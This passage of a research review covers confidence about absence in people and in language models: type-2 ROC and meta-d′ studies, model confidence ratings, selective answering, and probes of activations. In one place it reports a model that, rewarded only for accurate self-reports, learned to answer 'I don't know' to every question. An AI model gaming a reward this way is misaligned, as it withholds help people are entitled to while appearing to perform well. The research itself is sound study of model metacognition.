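Researchers test whether judging absence is special by comparing detection, in which people say whether anything was there, with a task in which something is always there and people say what it was. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2014), in *The subjective experience of object recognition*, showed 46 people pictures that were either degraded or followed by a masking pattern. In the detection task, the picture contained an animal or a scrambled texture. In the categorization task, it always contained an animal, and participants said whether it belonged to a target category such as cats. Accuracy was about 73% to 74% in both tasks.

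After "no" responses, the area under the type-2 ROC was 0.09 lower in detection than in categorization, for both masked and degraded pictures. After "yes" responses, the difference was only 0.01. The gap came from correct rejections, which participants made with less confidence in the detection task. Meuwese and colleagues attribute this to participants having seen nothing in particular when they correctly said "no animal", whereas they may have seen a fish when they correctly said "not a cat".

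Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, used simpler stimuli and scanned 35 participants' brains as they responded. In discrimination blocks, a striped patch appeared in visual noise for 33 milliseconds, and participants judged which way it was tilted. In detection blocks, half the trials contained only noise, and participants judged whether a patch was present. After each judgment, they rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The two tasks were about equally difficult, with a d′ of 1.48 for detection and 1.50 for discrimination. Participants said "yes" on 49% of detection trials, so they were not generally reluctant to report a patch.

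Participants gave the top confidence rating to 46% of their "yes" responses and 26% of their "no" responses. Their ratings also separated right from wrong decisions better after "yes" than after "no", while the two tilt responses did not differ in this respect. Confidence was clearly less informative after "no" than in discrimination. It was slightly more informative after "yes" than in discrimination, but not significantly so (p = 0.07).

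The brain results are harder to interpret. If judging absence means imagining what one would have seen, the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, should be involved, because earlier work had linked it to tracking alternatives. The planned analysis tested whether activity there rose or fell steadily with confidence, and showed no difference between tasks or between "yes" and "no" answers. A later analysis found a U-shaped pattern in detection but not in discrimination, with the most activity at both ends of the confidence scale. The U was similar after "yes" and "no", so it is evidence of a difference between detection and discrimination, not between absence and presence. The best evidence of a difference between absence and presence came from an exploratory search of the whole brain, in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in controlling attention,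 fell more steeply with confidence after "no" than after "yes".

Mazor and colleagues compared these patterns with three models, and none fitted all of them. A model with a wider curve for presence predicted a U mainly after "yes". A model in which people monitor their own attention predicted the difference between "yes" and "no", but also a U in discrimination. A third model, in which people keep adjusting their threshold as they learn about the stimuli, predicted a U only in detection. It also predicted more activity when people changed their response between two trials of the same type, but only one frontopolar subregion showed this effect, and only weakly.

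### Failures of vision and failures of attention

People miss things because the signal is too weak or because their attention is elsewhere. Kanai, Walsh and Tseng (2010), in *Subjective discriminability of invisibility*, used confidence to tell these two causes apart. They measured how well confidence separates correct rejections from misses, using only the trials on which people said no target was present. If the area under the resulting ROC curve is 0.5, missing a target feels the same as seeing an empty display.

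Researchers made targets hard to see in six ways. With low contrast, masking or flash suppression (in which a flashing image shown to one eye hides a target shown to the other), people could not tell their misses from true absences. They could to some extent with a second task, uncertainty about where the target would appear, or the attentional blink. The attentional blink is a brief period after spotting one target in a rapid stream of images, when people often miss a second.

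Mazor's explanation is that people have some access to lapses in their attention but not to faults in the incoming signal. They can therefore trust their failure to see anything more when they know they were alert than when they know they were distracted. But this access has limits. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) studied people who failed to report an unexpected stimulus while their attention was on something else. Even those who confidently denied noticing anything unusual did better than chance on a follow-up left-or-right question about the stimulus, so they had some information about it despite their confidence.

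### Which absences count

If the difficulty lies in reasoning from a default assumption of "nothing there", it should also appear when only a part or a feature is missing, or when an object looks the way people expect. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested this in six experiments, fixing their predictions and analyses before they collected the data. Each experiment had at least 106 participants and used a pair of stimuli known to produce an asymmetry in visual search. For example, people find a Q among Os faster than an O among Qs, supposedly because the Q has an extra feature. A seventh, exploratory experiment with 105 participants used a striped patch and plain noise to check that the method could detect the usual asymmetry.

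In the table, the first stimulus in each pair counts as "present" and the second as "absent". The confidence gap is average confidence in the first response minus average confidence in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stimuli | Confidence gap | Type-2 area, "present" | Type-2 area, "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q / O | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| C / O | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tilted / vertical line | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
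| Curved / straight line | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Upward- / downward-tilted cube | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Flipped / normal N | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Striped patch / noise | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The prediction about average confidence held for the four pairs that differ in a visible feature. It failed for the cubes, and the result for the letter N was the opposite of the prediction, with people more confident about the familiar form. The prediction about the type-2 area failed in all six. The difference for Q and O was no larger than the participants' response bias alone would produce, and C and O showed a clear difference opposite to the prediction. Only the striped patch and noise produced the expected result.

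Mazor and colleagues conclude that the weaker insight into absence probably comes from low-level vision rather than a general habit of default reasoning. The experiments also show that lower confidence about absence and less informative confidence about absence are separate effects, since missing features produced only the first. However, the striped patch was also the only stimulus with reduced contrast, and the way researchers make a stimulus hard to see can itself affect the asymmetry.

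A similar contrast appears in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, where Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018) tested whether people with good insight into their vision also have good insight into their memory. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each. When people chose between two items in both tasks, their M-ratios for vision and memory correlated at 0.31. When the memory task instead showed one pattern and people judged whether it was old, the correlation was 0.07. When both tasks used single-item questions, it was 0.09.

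Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to "no" responses. In the second experiment, meta-d′ for memory was 1.51 after "yes" and 0.99 after "no". The third experiment showed a gap in the same direction, but it was smaller and not significant. The visual task in that experiment, which asked whether circles were larger or smaller than a standard, showed no such gap. This fits the idea that the problem is specific to absence, because small circles are just as visible as large ones, whereas there is no memory of a new pattern to find. In the same experiment, meta-d′ for vision correlated with meta-d′ for memory at 0.24 after "yes" and 0.15 after "no". Only the first correlation was significant, but with 100 people the difference between them is too small to show that "no" responses are responsible. The fall from 0.31 to 0.07 was also only just significant on a one-sided test.

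To avoid the problem, Lee and colleagues recommend showing two stimuli on every trial, one of which can be blank, and asking which contained the target. This works well for studying metacognition in general but does not help in studying absence, because participants never have to report that nothing was there.

### How a wider curve produces the same asymmetry

All of these findings could have a simpler explanation. A stimulus adds variability to the evidence, for instance because its effect on the visual system differs from trial to trial. The distribution of evidence would then be wider for "present" trials than for "absent" trials.

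This comparison uses two ideal observers, the one with d′ = 2 from the previous section and one whose "present" curve is wider. For both, evidence on absent trials has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both answer "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold of 1, and their confidence is high when the evidence is more than one unit from that threshold. On present trials, the evidence has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for the first observer, and a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the second. Both have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so their decisions are equally good.

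| | Equal widths | Wider "present" curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hits with high confidence | 59% | 75% |
| False alarms with high confidence | 14% | 14% |
| Type-2 area after "yes" | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Correct rejections with high confidence | 59% | 59% |
| Misses with high confidence | 14% | 30% |
| Type-2 area after "no" | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The important change is that more of the misses are highly confident. A miss is highly confident when the evidence on a present trial falls below 0. This happens on 2.3% of present trials with equal widths, and on 4.8% with the wider curve, where 0 is only 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. Misses make up 15.9% of present trials in both cases, so the proportion made with high confidence rises from 14% to 30%. The wider curve also produces more very strong evidence of presence, and so more confident hits.

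Researchers estimate the relative widths of the two curves by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at each confidence cut-off. If both curves are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for absent trials divided by the one for present trials. For the striped patch and noise, Mazor and colleagues found a median slope of 0.86, so the "present" curve was about 1.16 times as wide as the "absent" curve. With that slope and the participants' average accuracy of 76%, an unbiased observer with perfect self-monitoring would have areas of about 0.76 after "yes" and 0.68 after "no". The participants' areas were 0.75 and 0.68.

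This match is less impressive than it looks because the slope and the areas come from the same confidence ratings, so they are largely different descriptions of the same data. This also applies to another finding from that experiment, a correlation of 0.64 across participants between the variance ratio and the size of the asymmetry.

In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020) applied the unequal-width explanation to the difference between perceptual and attentional failures. Their 35 participants looked for animals in a rapid stream of pictures. The researchers hid the animal by scrambling the picture on some trials and relied on the attentional blink on others. Accuracy was close to 70% in both conditions. Confidence after "no" was more informative in the blink condition, but the difference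 was only just significant (p = 0.046), and there was no significant difference after "yes". The average slope was 0.87 with scrambling and 1.11 with the blink, as the explanation requires. However, the unequal-width model fitted significantly better than the equal-width one for only 17 participants with scrambling and 12 with the blink.

### Telling the explanations apart

Kellij and colleagues acknowledge that curves of equal width, with noisier confidence after "no", could also produce their data, as in Maniscalco and Lau's simulation. They propose estimating the widths without confidence ratings, by changing the rewards or how often targets appear. They would then check whether those widths predict the asymmetry in a separate session with ratings. If the widths predict it, the asymmetry was already in the evidence behind the decision. If the decisions imply equal widths but the asymmetry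 remains, it must arise in the confidence judgment.

Response times are easier to collect, and Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau report in *Don't use d′ for visual detection* that an unequal-variance analysis can use them in place of confidence ratings. But people tend to respond faster when they are more confident, so response times may share some of the ratings' flaws. Another option, which Mazor and colleagues suggest as a test of their brain findings, is a discrimination task in which one of two visible categories varies more than the other. If confidence is less informative after people choose the less variable category, then unequal variance is enough to produce the asymmetry, even when people don't have to infer that something is absent.

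Even a clean estimate of the widths would not rule out the self-model, because monitoring one's own attention can change those widths. In a simulation by Mazor, the evidence averages 0 on absent trials and 3 + ε on present ones, where ε is the current effect of attention. Both ε and the random noise in the evidence have a standard deviation of 1. An observer who cannot sense ε uses a fixed threshold, so the evidence has a variance of 2 on present trials and 1 on absent ones. The slope is then 0.71, and confidence is less informative about absence.

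An observer who can sense ε should place the threshold halfway between the two means, at (3 + ε)/2. The evidence measured from this threshold has a variance of 1.25 on both kinds of trial, so the slope is 1 and the asymmetry disappears. If the observer overestimates the effect of attention and moves the threshold by the full ε, the variance is 1 on present trials and 2 on absent trials. The slope is then 1.41, and confidence is more informative about absence than about presence.

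This may explain the slope of 1.11 in the attentional blink. If the blink blocks some targets and lets others through, it should make the evidence on present trials more variable and push the slope below 1. A slope above 1 is easier to explain if people know roughly when their attention has lapsed and overcorrect for it. To test this idea, researchers could measure attention independently on each trial, for example from brain activity before the stimulus appears, and check whether people demand stronger evidence before saying "yes" when they are more attentive. Changing the rewards would not test it, because that would shift the whole moving threshold without changing the slope.

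## Type-2 and meta-d′ measurements of neural networks

When a language model chooses between two answers and rates its confidence, the ratings reflect roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the sensitivity behind its choices. This evidence comes mainly from one study of three models. Most other published values come from open-ended questions, where the M-ratio has no clear meaning and errors in marking the answers can create spurious effects.

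Type-2 measurement of neural networks is older than language models. In 2010, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans described networks that learned to wager high on another network's right answers and low on its wrong ones. These wagers play the same role as confidence ratings.

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, later compared two measures of confidence in image classifiers called predictive coding networks, which settle on an interpretation of an image by reducing the prediction errors between their layers. The internal measure uses the errors that remain under each candidate label, and the other uses the output probabilities. With standard training, the internal measure had the lower AUROC2 in all six conditions. Cacioli argues that this is because the internal measure is roughly the output measure plus a remainder that training never tied to accuracy. In a follow-up with ten training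 runs, the internal measure's AUROC2 was 0.082 lower than the output measure's under standard training, but 0.008 higher in a network that also ran predictions in both directions. Confidence measured inside a network is therefore not always better than confidence measured from its output.

Cacioli has also used wagers to test 20 recent language models. After each multiple-choice answer, the model decided whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Some models kept almost every answer, some withdrew almost every answer, and others were selective. The more accurate models tended to have lower type-2 sensitivity, but this is hard to interpret without correcting for type-1 performance, since a very accurate model makes few errors and those errors may be the hardest to detect.

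### Meta-d′ on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean made that correction with tasks that have exactly two possible answers, as meta-d′ requires. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, which were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each trial was a new conversation with one sentence, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the sentiment task, where very high sensitivity made errors scarce, and 10,000 of each of the others.

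| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
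| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Deleted "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Deleted "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1. DeepSeek's results show why it matters to divide meta-d′ by d′. Its M-ratio is nearly the same on sentiment and deletions, although its AUROC2 falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Its confidence is less informative on deletions because it is much worse at finding them, rather than at recognizing its own errors. Across the nine rows, AUROC2 and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

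The two measures can even produce opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. Within a single task, where the models mostly had similar d′ values, the rankings largely agreed.

Mistral's AUROC2 of 0.55 on deletions is low partly because it used essentially two of the five ratings. The other models also used only part of the scale outside the sentiment task. On a continuous scale, an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86 would reach an AUROC2 of about 0.64. Meta-d′ allows for limited use of the scale by estimating where the cut-offs between ratings lie, but with so few ratings in use, that estimate depends heavily on the assumption of two bell curves of equal width. For someone who has only Mistral's ratings to go on, AUROC2 is a better guide than meta-d′ to how much they help.

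In the sentiment task, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave their lowest confidence rating, so reversing those answers would have improved accuracy. Fewer than 2% of trials got this rating. Servajean and Servajean attribute the result to the positions of the models' thresholds. A model with a high threshold for answering "positive" will answer "negative" in some cases where the evidence slightly favors "positive". Those cases lie close to the threshold, so they get low confidence, and most of the answers are wrong.

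### Detecting a deleted word

The deletion task applies meta-d′ directly to the detection of a missing word. Servajean and Servajean took sentences that contained at least one "the" and removed one "the" from about half of them. The model had to classify each sentence as intact or not, with no other answer allowed.

GPT-5 was far better at this than the other two models. Its d′ of 2.84 corresponds to an accuracy of about 92% for an unbiased observer, compared with about 73% for the others. GPT-5 could reason before answering, whereas DeepSeek ran in its non-thinking mode, so the gap may be partly because GPT-5 had a chance to check the sentence. GPT-5 also had the highest M-ratio, but the differences were too uncertain to show a meaningful advantage.

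The models did not generally have less insight into their own accuracy when they judged an absence. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had similar M-ratios on all three tasks. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.20 lower on deletions than on sentiment, but it was about as low on the speech and writing task, where nothing was missing.

Servajean and Servajean give one M-ratio per task, which averages over the two responses. The models could therefore still have the asymmetry found in people, whose confidence is less informative after they report that nothing was there. The study's trial data are public, so other researchers could fit the two responses separately.

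The roles of presence and absence are also less clear than in a visual experiment. Deleting "the" often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so a model can respond to the odd sequence of words without reasoning about what is missing. Other deletions are undetectable because the result is still grammatical, as when "The dogs barked" becomes "Dogs barked". A set that includes both kinds of deletion mixes easy and hard items, which tends to inflate the M-ratio.

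The experiment also doesn't measure the models' internal states. Both d′ and meta-d′ are calculated from what the models wrote, so the M-ratio compares one output with another. If a model's activations encoded the deletion but most of that information was lost before the answer, d′ and meta-d′ would both be low, and the M-ratio could still be close to 1. Detecting a missing "the" is also a different task from judging whether enough information remains to answer a question. The result shows that models can report some absences when asked and can partly tell when those reports are wrong.

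Medical questions come closer to testing the kind of missing evidence that matters for abstention. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), leaving out information lowered confidence by about 4.8 points, while adding conflicting information had no significant effect. Confidence was about 5.2 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones after adjustment for the strength of the evidence and whether any was missing. The overall AUROC2 was about 0.87, but pooling clear and ambiguous cases probably raised it, because a model can do well on the mixture by being more confident about the easier cases. The drop in confidence shows that missing information affected the ratings, but not that the effect was large enough to stop a model from giving an unsupported answer.

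### Open-ended answers have no type-1 decision

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tried to extend meta-d′ to ordinary factual questions. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than by asking the models for ratings. This average is higher when the model assigned a higher probability to its own wording.

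In the first version of the paper, AUROC2 and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. Mistral had the highest AUROC2 (0.86) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma had the lowest AUROC2 (0.75) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.05). Cacioli concluded that Mistral was the best of the four at discriminating facts and the worst at monitoring itself, but later dropped the M-ratio because open-ended questions contain no type-1 decision for it to describe.

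A meta-d′ analysis requires a choice between two types of item, and a model that names a city when asked where an actor comes from has not made one. Cacioli therefore treated correct and incorrect answers as the two types. The "response" was whether an answer's log-probability fell in the upper or lower half of all answers, though the model never decided which half an answer belonged in. "Confidence" was how far the log-probability was from the median.

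This mapping forces the M-ratio toward 1. Suppose that the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, in suitable units, follow two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1.4 apart. Any cutoff then gives a d′ of 1.4. Confidence is the log-probability's distance from that cutoff, with no added noise. The ideal observer behind meta-d′ computes confidence in exactly the same way, so meta-d′ is also 1.4 and the ratio is 1. If the means were only 0.2 apart, the log-probabilities would barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the ratio would still be 1.

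Only sampling error or a departure from equal bell curves can move the ratio away from 1, and neither reflects insight. Three of the four M-ratios were statistically indistinguishable from 1. The exception was Mistral, which also had the most unequal curves, and that may fully explain its apparently poor self-monitoring. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions by relabeling answers as right or wrong, but that doing so may violate its assumptions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) recommends meta-d′ because it controls for type-1 sensitivity, but this only helps if there is a type-1 decision.

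The M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 that Dai and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond 0–100* have a similar problem. They asked six models to answer multiple-choice and arithmetic questions and rate their confidence. Their d′ measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, so it too is not the sensitivity of a separate decision. Dividing each model's average meta-d′ by its average M-ratio gives roughly the d′ they used. This estimate is between 1.92 and 2.01 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. Their M-ratio is therefore close to meta-d′ divided by 2, and it ranks the six models in the same order as AUROC2.

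Their findings about rating scales don't depend on that division. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. Ratings were modestly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and least informative on a scale from 0 to 5. For GPT-5.2, switching from the 0 to 100 scale to the 0 to 20 scale raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92. Smaller models' ratings can be even more concentrated. When Cacioli asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters for numerical ratings, about 92% of the ratings were at the top of the scale.

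The forced mapping also undermines a result about quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. Cacioli had set out to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confidence in the subject where its M-ratio was lowest, but which subject that was depended on how precisely the weights were stored. The M-ratio rankings of subjects under the two formats had a correlation of zero, while the AUROC2 rankings were identical. Cacioli's summary still uses the M-ratio and presents this result as quantization reshaping the model's metacognition.

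A simpler reading is that these M-ratios contain little except noise. In the original analysis of the 224,000 answers, the estimates for individual subjects already had wide uncertainty, and only Mistral showed a significant difference between any two subjects. If the true ratios are all near 1, the order of the estimates will be mostly random, and there is no reason for it to be the same in another format. Cacioli did trace the instability to the division by d′. Under either reading, the instability is a reason not to use M-ratios to decide where a model needs training.

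### Errors in marking the answers

In the next version of the paper, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with meta-I2r, the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. It needs only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, so it works for open-ended questions. The main new finding was that more accurate models had less informative confidence, but this result disappeared when Cacioli corrected the marking.

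The original marking program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers and allowed small differences in spelling, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was embedded in a long sentence. In a companion study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) checked 1,200 of the program's judgments by hand and found that it had accepted 1.3% of wrong answers but rejected 30.1% of correct ones. Wordy answers caused about a third of these rejections, and gaps in the lists of accepted answers caused more than half.

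At the time, Cacioli argued that these errors would lower all the estimates without changing their order, because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument may work for comparing temperatures within one model, but it fails for comparing models, because some are wordier than others. The program had underestimated the accuracy of the wordiest model.

Such errors can also make confidence look more informative than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Santilli and colleagues that if longer answers tend to have lower confidence, and the marking program also tends to reject longer answers, confidence will predict the program's mistakes. Anyone who relies on the program's marks will then mistake this for the model's insight into its own errors. The paper found that length alone predicted correctness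 on a set of mathematics problems with an area of 0.965, but it rules out this distortion there because its marking required an exact match. Cacioli's program also looked for exact matches first, so exact matching prevents the distortion only if the final answer is separate from the text around it.

With corrected marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower occurs by chance one time in six, so neither result supports the original claim. Cacioli now attributes most of the apparent relationship to the marking program.

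The corrected marks still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of those that the new program rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Small differences between models could therefore come from marking errors.

Few researchers would notice a problem like this. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 marked the answers automatically, and only 14 of those compared the automatic marks with human ones. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem, as do tasks like the deleted "the", where the experimenter knows the right answer and the model can respond in only two ways.

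### Gains from selective answering

Some of Cacioli's findings held under the new marks. The most informative model confidence removed about twice as much uncertainty as the least informative, which was Gemma's on both sets of questions. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, where it removed 8% of the uncertainty for Gemma and 26% for the base version of Llama. On popular culture, it removed 28% for Gemma and 33% for base Llama. Raising the temperature made every model less accurate. It also made base Llama's confidence more informative, but hardly changed how informative the other models' confidence was.

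The most practically important finding is that the order of the four models by meta-I2r exactly matched the order of their accuracy gains from selective answering, in which a system withholds its lowest-confidence answers. Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest log-probabilities. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the instruction-tuned version. Gemma started higher but gained less, rising from 62.7% to 80.1%. The relationship between meta-I2r and these gains was the only one that became stronger after the correction.

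The match is partly expected, because the gain and meta-I2r are both computed from the same confidence values and marks. If confidence separates right from wrong answers well, discarding the least confident half must improve accuracy. AUROC2 also ranked the models in the same order as meta-I2r, so it would have predicted the gains equally well. The result does establish that the log-probabilities contained usable information about errors, even though the models answered every time. An outside program could use that information to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

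Selective answering can also lower accuracy. In related work on 20 models, Cacioli found that some had confidence signals that were unrelated to accuracy or even reversed. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of questions when it answered all of them, but on only 11.3% of the 10% it was most confident about. Meta-I would count a reversed signal as information, just like a normal one, whereas AUROC2 would show the reversal by falling below 0.5.

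### Training models to report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used type-2 d′ rather than meta-d′ because they wanted to ask open-ended questions. They asked the model each trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether it knew the answer. They counted a "yes" as high confidence.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The published accuracies and error rates imply that GPT-5.2 claimed to know 95% of the answers it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with 84% and 53% for Claude. The two models separated known from unknown answers about equally well by this measure, but GPT-5.2 claimed knowledge much more readily.

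The small open models that Park and colleagues tested scored between 0.04 and 0.64. To improve the models, the researchers used an evolution strategy. This training method adds random noise to a model's weights to create many variants, tests them all, and shifts the weights toward the variants that did best. A variant earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew. The point for right answers was needed because, when the researchers initially rewarded only the self-reports, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made it easy to report correctly that it didn't know.

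The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

| Model size | Type-2 d′ before | Type-2 d′ after | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

As described earlier, type-2 d′ can change when only the thresholds move. AUROC2 does not depend on any one cut-off, because it uses the model's graded probability of saying "yes". It also rose with training, but the smallest model's gain appears smaller by this measure. That model's AUROC2 rose from 0.67 to 0.75. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an increase in the distance between them from about 0.63 to 0.96, which is less than half the increase in type-2 d′. Before training, the smallest model's probabilities already contained information about its knowledge that its "yes" and "no" replies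 did not convey. Neither measure corrects for type-1 performance as the M-ratio does, and the accuracy of the two larger models rose considerably during training.

The models could have learned which topics they tend to know about instead of checking whether they could recall each answer. To test this, Park and colleagues taught the smallest model facts about invented events and then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed near 51%. Familiarity with real-world topics can't explain the increase, though some invented facts may have been recognizably easier than others.

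The training also raised the agreement between the models' abstentions and their knowledge, from 60% to 78% for the medium-sized model and by smaller amounts for the other two. The prompt for this test, which was not used in training, told the models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know. The agreement score does not correct for how often a model abstains, so it is weaker evidence than type-2 d′.

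Training in the other direction did not have the same benefit. Park and colleagues also used R-Tuning, an existing method for teaching a model to abstain on questions beyond its knowledge. The model's score on R-Tuning's own abstention measure rose from 15% to 93%, but its type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Its replies about whether it knew the answer matched whether it answered correctly on 78.5% of questions, up from 60.4%. But it now answered only 21.2% of questions correctly, so it could have reached 78.8% by always replying that it did not know the answer.

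## Reading the internal signal that evidence is missing

The internal–output gap can exist only if a model's activations differ between questions with missing evidence and questions with complete evidence. Probe results suggest that they do, at least for questions about a passage of text. It is harder to establish exactly what the probes detect and whether the models use it.

### Noticing that text is missing

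Language models are often bad at noticing missing text, which is some reason to doubt that a signal exists. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The researchers scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

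Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted unrelated lines into the poems and code changes instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier token, and takes in information from the tokens whose keys match. A deleted line leaves no tokens, so there is no key to match. As support, they report that scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker wherever they had deleted something. But a marker would make the task easier for any reader, even one that didn't use attention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 91.4% on the number sequences without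 any written reasoning, so a model that uses attention can still find gaps.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5, for example, was good at detecting a deleted "the". But the weakness persisted in a 2026 study by Fox, Markham and colleagues, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which used a harder task that gave models no intact copy to compare. The study tested eight versions of a language-model checker that compares medical notes with a transcript of the consultation. It used 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a correct note and a copy with one error. The checkers scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance.

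Rewording the instructions changed how readily the checkers flagged notes but did not make them usefully better at detecting omissions. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one helped more. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the omissions with a 6.2% false-alarm rate, and another caught 24.6% with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. Those rates give d′ values of 1.20 and 1.24, so the two versions are about equally sensitive and differ mainly in their criterion.

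The list helps because it replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with questions about whether particular facts are present. A math problem with a missing number gives some of the same guidance without a list, since anyone trying to calculate the book's original price will look for the discount. A model that does badly on AbsenceBench may therefore still detect that a question lacks enough evidence. Neither test shows what the activations contained when a model missed an omission.

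### How to train and test a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activations at one token and one layer, h, and calculates

P(insufficient) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty for large weights. The language model itself does not change.

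*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to read this signal carefully. The researchers tested whether activations reveal what a request requires, including whether the model needs information from an outside source to fulfill it. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt.

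Choo and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer on 1,600 requests, kept the layer that did best on another 160, and used different requests for the final test. Choosing the layer on the test requests would have made the result too high, because the best of 32 layers scores highest partly by chance. They also wrote many of the requests in groups of eight about the same scenario and kept each group together in training, validation or testing, so that the probe couldn't score higher by recognizing a scenario it had already seen. Studies that generate questions from templates need to hold out whole templates for the same reason.

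In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for outside information was right on 97.3% of 920 test requests. To check whether keywords could explain the probes' accuracy, Choo and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone and wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One contained a statement that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, followed by a question about how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On the 220 misleading requests, the probes in four models were 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier.

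When Choo and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests in words, the models did much worse than the probes. This is weaker evidence of an internal–output gap than it seems, because the probes learned the categories from 1,600 labeled examples and the models got only four.

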